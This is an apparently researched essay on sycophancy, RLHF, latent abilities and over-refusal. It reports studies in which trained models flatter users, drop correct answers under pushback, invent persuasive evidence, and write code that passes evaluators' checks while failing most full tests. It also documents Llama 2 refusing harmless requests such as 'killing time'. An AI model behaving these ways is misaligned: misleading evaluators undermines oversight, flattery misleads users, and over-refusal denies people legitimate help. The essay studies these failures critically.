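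The evidence that preference training causes this is more mixed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. They conclude only that human preferences contribute to sycophancy.

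### Convincing people of wrong answers

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether ordinary preference training also makes wrong answers harder to detect.

The researchers used two tasks with answers they could check. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained this model, based on Llama 2, separately against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with an average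 of 2.4 simple tests.

The researchers then paid people to judge 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after it on each dataset. The 35 people judging the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
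|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, people judging the reading task were less accurate than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF.

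Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through its argument. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read but more likely to pass the tests people wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF, which had failed the evaluator's first test.

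However, the reading experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during training, which they estimate left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models saw no story. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was little left to reward except a persuasive argument. In their reproduction, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

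Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, but let both models read the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Access to the story explains most of that gain, because when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

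*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to read it. Raters do judge answers they can't check, but the people in this study had the story in front of them, so the reward model had much less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

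The reading results are therefore poor evidence about how often well-run RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one, which could also happen with questions at the edge of human expertise. The programming results are less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the training setup, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They haven't repeated either study with human judges.

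### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say misleading behaviour has already appeared in commercial products that learn from users' feedback, which differs from paid raters' judgements.

OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

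The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, these ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

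Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic test results were good, although none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

In this case, the approval came from the people who had asked the questions. A company can't close the gap between approval and need simply by replacing raters with users, because someone arguing with their sister may give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes the argument worse. The episode is also some evidence against the critics, since OpenAI's usual training had apparently kept the tendency to please users under better control.

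### Where newer models learn to give in

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, spanning the base model, training on demonstrations, preference training and release. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training.

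That supports the claim that alignment training teaches models to give in. It is weaker evidence that raters' approval is the cause, because some of the versions tested seem to have learned only from demonstrations. Those demonstrations may have come from sycophantic assistants, since developers often train new models on answers that existing models wrote. It is also unclear how much the base models' firmness shows, since they haven't learned to act as assistants.

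Changing an answer after an objection can be sensible. Suppose a user objects to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model was 70% sure of its answer, it should be only 37% sure after an objection, so changing the answer is reasonable. If it was 99% sure, it should still be 96% sure and keep its answer. A model that treats objections as evidence would therefore abandon low-confidence answers far more often than high-confidence ones. But when users named an alternative answer, most of the models with further training abandoned both kinds equally often, which looks much more like deference.

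Yao and colleagues had to use open models because companies rarely publish intermediate versions of their commercial models, so the results may not carry over to the leading assistants. It is also not entirely clear what such tests measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways that researchers define sycophancy, and pointed out that the studies don't examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A user might regard the same reply as flattery, politeness or a fair concession.

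### How much better feedback could help

Defenders of RLHF can cite two checks by Ouyang and colleagues, but neither would detect a weakness that most people share, such as trusting a confident tone or preferring familiar text. In the first, raters who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test liked InstructGPT about as much as the other raters did. In the second, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, only slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose choices they had learned from.

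Developers can avoid training on human approval where a program can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. No program can check feedback on a poem or advice about a sister, and even for code, tests only cover what someone thought to test. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was itself an automatic check, and the model learned to pass two simple tests without solving the problem.

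The rise from 49% to 72% after the models could read the whole story suggests that the judge's information matters a great deal, although the language model also gained access to the story. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model may not use all the information it has. When they put a user's explicit request for truthful answers before each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic answers. The improvement was limited, and a hypothetical judge that always prefers the truth did much better. On the hardest misconceptions, when each judge chose the best of 4,096 answers, about 25% of the truth-preferring judge's choices were sycophantic, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model.

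Fresh comparisons help with over-optimisation too. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected new judgements of their latest models' answers and retrained the reward model on them, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants. But the judging also got harder, as the final reward model matched 74% of people's choices between answers from the early models and only 67% between answers from the latest ones. Even an expert rater also could not know about a lease that the café owner never mentioned.

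Critics also face the difficulty of determining what a user needs without asking someone to judge it. The café owner may already know about the rent and have a rich relative. In its first post about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A model that constantly looked past what people ask for to find what they really need would be patronising and often wrong.

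One way around this is to let users judge later, when they know how things turned out. A company could ask them after a month whether they would take the same advice again. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't test the remedy. Many users won't reply, and those who do may credit or blame the model for luck. The answers would also arrive slowly. The café owner might need a year to find out that the rent was too high, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about that time.

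## Does training remove abilities, create them, or change which ones appear?

Saying that training redirects an ability assumes that the model had it before training and still has it afterwards, whether the training steers the model toward what users need or only toward what raters approve of. Training creates an ability if it produces a model that can write a working program when no method could have got one from the base model. It removes an ability if the base model could translate French and no method can get a translation from the aligned model.

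Researchers can't tell from scores on ordinary requests whether training removed an ability, created one, or changed which ones appear, because those scores only measure what a model does by default. They have to look, both before and after training, for abilities the model has but doesn't show by default.

### How to look for a latent ability

Under an early proposal for measuring the alignment of language models, people would count how often a model does obviously worse on a task than it could. This requires some idea of what the model could do. As a start, experienced users would write down their guesses. The proposal's own list of what the largest models of the time could do included telling common misconceptions from correct answers, but not mental arithmetic beyond a few digits or meeting four conditions at once. Such a list goes out of date with every new model, so researchers also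 need ways to check it.

Researchers can change the prompt to look for an ability. Each model needs its own search, because a prompt that makes a base model answer well may do little for an assistant, and no search can cover every possible prompt. Worked examples can also teach the task, so one proposal gave special weight to prompts that would not help a person do it better. Presenting a question as a text to complete meets that standard, but showing a solved problem of the same kind does not.

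Researchers can also sample many answers to the same prompt, which reveals solutions that the model finds only rarely. But some of these solutions may be luck, since even random tokens would spell out a correct one given enough samples. Sampling can also miss abilities. In Anthropic's early coding experiments, a good prompt produced solutions that a hundred ordinary attempts had not.

Light fine-tuning is the most powerful of these tests and the hardest to interpret. Suppose an aligned model has stopped translating French, and training on a hundred sentence pairs restores its old score. Nobody could learn French from a hundred sentences, so most of the knowledge must have survived. But if the lost skill was putting dates into a certain format, a hundred examples might have taught it again. It would help to train a model that never had the skill on the same examples, as a control, and measure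 how well it performs.

A model that passes any of these tests has the ability, unless the test itself taught it, but a model that fails may still have it. According to the early proposal, about the best evidence that a model lacks an ability is that it still can't do the task after being trained directly on a reward. So it is much easier to show that an ability survived training than to show that training destroyed it.

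### Aligned behaviour from a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states the strongest version of the redirection view. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model.

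"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model trained on 1,000 prompts and answers without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation although its training data contained none, and adding 30 conversations made it much better at this.

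These are impressive results for a thousand examples, but they don't show that the rest of alignment training is unnecessary. Raters still preferred GPT-4 on 57% of the prompts. LIMA was also unreliable at refusing. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Training on ten refusals improved the safety of the reasoning model s1.1-7B far more, but that model was built from an assistant that had already been through alignment training, so the refusals probably revived something it had already learned.

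Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to do without alignment training altogether. They began by having Llama 2 7B Chat, an aligned model, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base version the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two models differed, the aligned model's token was often one like "However", "sorry" or "Remember", which shapes an answer without adding facts. The differences also shrank as the answer went on.

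The researchers then wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample answers in an assistant's style. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored their safety. URIAL raised the average score of the Llama 2 70B base model from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of the version with RLHF. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model scored 4.63, while Mistral's aligned version scored 4.44. On Llama 2 7B, the RLHF version still scored higher than the base model with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33, almost entirely because its answers were safer.

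In a few cases the prompted base model also avoided mistakes that the aligned one made. Mistral's assistant denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model prompted with URIAL gave the new name. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. These examples illustrate a possible loss of knowledge and willingness, but we can't infer from them how common such losses are.

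### Few changed tokens can matter a lot

Alignment training can give a model an ability the base model lacked, even if it changes only a small share of the tokens the model produces. Similarly, two chess players might agree on 38 of the 40 moves in a game, and the other two moves might decide who wins.

In the token comparison by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, the base model always worked from an answer that the aligned model had begun, which also made agreement easier. After "Here are three ways to", for example, a base model will usually continue with a list. Their figures show that it can continue an aligned answer. The URIAL results are better evidence that it can write one from the start, although the scores partly reward the style shown in the prompt. The researchers say that training may still be needed for coding, mathematics and agents.

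Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and produced 90.5% of the full gain, raising accuracy to 18.4%.

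The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounts for about 35% of that gain. One word can't teach a model mathematics, so the base model must already have had that part of the ability. The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. When the researchers kept the opening word but used the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't match the benefit of the trained model's choices either, and a sampling method that favours answers already likely under the base model gave no consistent improvement on these problems.

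A better rule or prompt might recover the rest, so we can't conclude that the training created it. The training was also in mathematics, not alignment. But the result shows that counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure how much a model has learned.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) poses a similar challenge to *LIMA*. It compares a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific training led to far better results on those tasks, so teaching a model an assistant's style doesn't bring out everything it can do. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that ability comes from pretraining, because a thousand maths problems may also draw out what a model already knows.

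"Shallow" has a further meaning in safety research, where some accounts hold that training changes a model's refusals but leaves much of what underlies them intact. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat these accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not as settled explanations. The broader claim that alignment is shallow seems to warrant the same caution. Much of the tone and format of an aligned answer is easy to get from a base model, but there is much less evidence that this is true of difficult reasoning or reliable refusals.

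### One attempt or many

The most common way to measure latent capability on problems with checkable answers is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose model A solves every problem on a test with probability 0.1 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%. Model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others, so it scores 60% at both. Model A overtakes model B at nine attempts. Model B is better for someone who asks once and uses the answer, while model A is better for a researcher who can let it try many times and has a program that recognises a correct solution.

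In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ from those $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer in ten, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training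 raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

The base model could solve nearly every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more often but adds no new ones and removes some old ones. If so, it moves a model from something like A toward something like B. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, instead raised the score at every number of attempts.

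Their claim that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model rests partly on perplexity. These solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more likely ones, but the test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. A solution can also have low perplexity even if the base model is very unlikely to produce a few decisive steps. For example, if the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 each and the ten crucial ones a probability of 0.01 each, the solution's perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would choose all ten crucial tokens only once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts.

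### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the correct answer to about 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts per problem, so a high pass@1024 does not necessarily mean that a model can do mathematics.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. (They are a different team from the one that studied misleading answers.) By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

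Their explanation starts from how the algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO, assigns credit. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which reaches it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound attempts average 0.49 above that and unsound ones 0.21 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

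This weakens the claim that training narrows what a model can do, but doesn't refute it. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning. The researchers checked its reliability by hand, but if it overrated tidy reasoning, the results would favour the trained model. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the solutions themselves. Of 25 very hard school problems that their base model got right at least once, it had solved 24 with correct reasoning at least once. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

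### Which crossovers are real

The point at which the original model overtakes the trained one is called a crossover. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-tested nine public models trained with verifiable rewards and found that most apparent crossovers could be due to chance. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence. All four appeared to cross, but only one passed the statistical test, and that one passed narrowly and failed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

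A limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model was cut off on 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version, DeepScaleR, on 12.2%, and no crossover appeared. At 16,000 tokens, a crossover appeared but could have been due to chance. At 32,000 tokens, where few answers were cut off, the evidence for a crossover was solid.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not seen in training, with 128 attempts per problem and the longer limit. One was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a 2025 project that attributed the crossovers to too little training. ProRL led its starting model by 11.4 points on one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points at 128. DeepScaleR, which is the same size, went from 7.6 points ahead to 2.0 behind. Longer training therefore did not prevent a crossover in ProRL, but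 crossovers are not inevitable, since two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The starting models were not base models, because they had already been trained on another model's reasoning.

ProRL's starting model solved two of the problems on 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one on 105 attempts and the other on none. Its average accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while the number of problems it solved at least once fell from two to one.

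Most hard problems became easier after training, and the losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. It usually still failed when given up to 4,096 tokens of the starting model's correct solution. This is better evidence of a lost ability than failing without that help, although light fine-tuning might still bring the solutions back.

Some of the loss may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues combined their base model with the model trained by reinforcement learning, which generated only the 4% of tokens where the two models' choices differed. The combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, and came close to the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt. It needs both models at every step, so it is a research tool rather than something a company would want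 to run.

### When training adds something new

GRPO has difficulty teaching a model to solve a problem that it never solves. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get all eight answers in a group wrong about 92% of the time. This limits what we can conclude when a model fails to learn from a reward, because the model may never have produced an answer that earned it.

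Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with help from a stronger model. To find problems at the edge of a model's ability, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem. They trained the model on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems. They repeated the cycle three times.

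Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is about the strongest evidence of a new ability that pass@k can provide, but the starting models might still have solved those problems if given a thousand attempts.

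Yang also found that the effect depends on the kind of training. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved but suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence. That view fits these results better than the claim that training never adds anything.

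### Separating alignment from the other training

None of the pass@k experiments above tests alignment. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, rewarding correct answers but not helpfulness or restraint. That isolates one kind of training very well, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model learns to please raters or refuse requests. The nearest comparison for preference training is Anthropic's from 2022, in which models trained with RLHF kept their lead in programming even at 100 attempts.

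Current assistants go through both kinds of training and usually learn to use tools as well, which is why comparing one with its base model can't isolate alignment. Imagine that a developer trained four versions of one model and got these scores on a mathematics test:

| | Without alignment training | With alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning on mathematics | 40% | 42% |
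| With reinforcement learning on mathematics | 70% | 66% |

Alignment lowered the released assistant's score by 4 points, but an outsider who can see only that assistant and the base model would find a gain of 26 points and might call it an alignment bonus. A study of models with no practice in mathematics would also give the wrong answer, because alignment would have raised their scores by 2 points.

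A good comparison would therefore train all four versions from the same base model, separate helpfulness training from refusal training, and include a control fine-tuned on neutral material, such as railway timetables, to account for ordinary forgetting. The order of training also matters, because teaching refusals in a separate final stage badly damaged reasoning. Researchers would then test each version on ordinary requests, with the best prompt they could find for it, over many attempts, and after light fine-tuning.

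The *Safety Tax* experiment included three of the four model versions needed to show whether the damage depended on the reasoning training. It lacked the original Qwen model with refusal training alone. Even with that version, the experiment would have covered only refusals, not alignment as a whole.

Such a study would be expensive because someone has to train every version, preferably more than once and at more than one size, but the testing can be efficient. Yang calculated how best to divide about a million sampled answers when looking for a small crossover like DeepScaleR's. With 128 attempts by each model on 4,000 problems, the test would detect the crossover 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 512 attempts on 1,000 problems.

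## What refusals cost the people who ask

Users have to look elsewhere whether a model doesn't know an answer or won't give it. Refusals can therefore hurt users even when the model is still capable of answering, and they hurt some users much more than others.

### Kinds of refusal

A refusal is justified if the answer would probably do more harm than good. A man who wants to poison his neighbour loses something when a model refuses to help him, but few people would want the developer to change that.

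Over-refusal is harder to define. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of over-refusal, defines it as several large developers do, as refusing to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every refusal that offers no other help, because a model can almost always say something safe. For example, it could tell someone who asks how to poison a person which symptoms call for an ambulance.

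A partial answer may leave out only the dangerous part of what the user asked for. The chemistry teacher, for example, might learn which cleaners to keep apart but not the quantities. Other responses may leave out something harmless, or obscure a complete answer with a pointless warning.

A separate filter can also block a request that the model would have answered. When the filter detects a restricted subject in the conversation, it stops the exchange or passes it to another model. To the user, this may look much like a refusal. But a filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't damage reasoning the way some refusal training has.

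### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues measured how strongly helping users and avoiding harm conflict. They trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons made by their crowdworkers, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the one trained only on harmlessness comparisons was also much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer.

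A reward model scores below chance when it systematically ranks the wrong answer higher. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the more detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model trained only on helpfulness will usually choose it. A model trained only on harmlessness learns to favour evasive answers, and it may favour them even for a harmless question about soup.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply the right standard to each.

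Better judgement may remove much of the conflict between helping legitimate users and refusing harmful requests. It can't remove all of it, because a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may type exactly the same words. The developer then has to decide whether the model should answer both or refuse both.

Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. To score well on harmful requests, a model only has to recognise them and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Bai and colleagues hoped for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". But because their crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answers, the models learned what to avoid and little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like.

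### Killing time and killing processes

By 2023, users were complaining that some chatbots refused requests because of a single alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this behaviour systematically with 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "coke" for the soft drink. Others place violence in a video game or ask for private information about fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing a request about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

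Two researchers classified each response by hand. They counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer was wrong.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, with its original standing instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
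| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a violent act in a safe setting, such as a game. When asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote anything harmful or illegal, then suggested ways to pass the time. Without those instructions, it explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

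Mistral's model answered almost every safe question, but it also answered even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 struck the best balance, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions. Most of the safe questions it refused were about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

Removing a few lines of instructions cut Llama 2's full refusals from 95 questions to 35 without changing the model's parameters. The model could evidently answer the questions it stopped refusing all along. Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistaken refusals to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. Meta, which makes Llama, dropped the instructions after these researchers and others criticized them.

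The researchers wrote these questions to provoke refusals, so the rates don't measure how often Llama 2 refused ordinary users. A set of 250 handwritten questions is also small, and developers can learn to pass it. The following year, *OR-Bench* introduced an automated procedure for generating large numbers of questions likely to provoke over-refusal.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares how five models handled harmful requests and legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models without standing instructions through its API, which developers use to build their own products, and with standing instructions on its consumer site, Claude.ai.

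| Model | Legitimate requests refused, API | Legitimate requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
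| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available | 97.09% | not available |

The standing instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5%, but also led it to refuse about one legitimate request in 300. On this test, there was still a trade-off between avoiding harm and answering legitimate requests, but it was very small.

Some responses that Anthropic graded as harmful may also have been useful. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give the dose for a drug injection but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says that it grades conservatively and that many such responses lost marks for procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Someone who works with drug users might consider this kind of partial answer the right one.

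These rates aren't comparable with those from XSTest, because Anthropic used its own questions and grading. It also ran the tests without the separate filters that monitor its released models. The near-zero figures show that the model itself rarely refuses a legitimate request, but a filter can still block one.

### Safer answers instead of refusals

Refusal training usually teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, then answer or decline. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, because the model has to guess the user's intention. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training based on the model's answer rather than the request. The model first learns to reason about a written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct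 and indirect help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer to a question about toxic gases gets 10 points for helpfulness and loses 30 for danger. A flat refusal gets zero. An answer that explains which products not to mix, what the symptoms are and when to leave the room gets 6 points, with no deduction for danger. This safe answer scores highest, and choosing it doesn't require working out whether the user is a teacher or a poisoner.

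OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which was trained with it, with the earlier reasoning model o3. The method improved safety on dual-use requests, made the remaining failures less severe and made the models substantially more helpful. It also did better than refusal training in both human and automatic evaluations. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 was a newer model that also differed in other ways.

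Part of the gain in helpfulness depends on what counts as help. Röttger and colleagues classified a response as a full refusal if it only offered an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A reward for indirect help could give the same response some credit. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the refusal but shaping it to include explanations and constructive alternatives. This is close to what Bai and colleagues had in mind with their hostage negotiator.

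How useful a partial answer is depends on the user's purpose. The chemistry teacher probably gets everything she needs. A security tester who has to show that an attack works gets very little from general advice about installing updates. Users may also mistake a partial answer for a complete one if they aren't told that something was left out.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 releases make it unusually easy to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is withholding it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but filters restrict it in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations.

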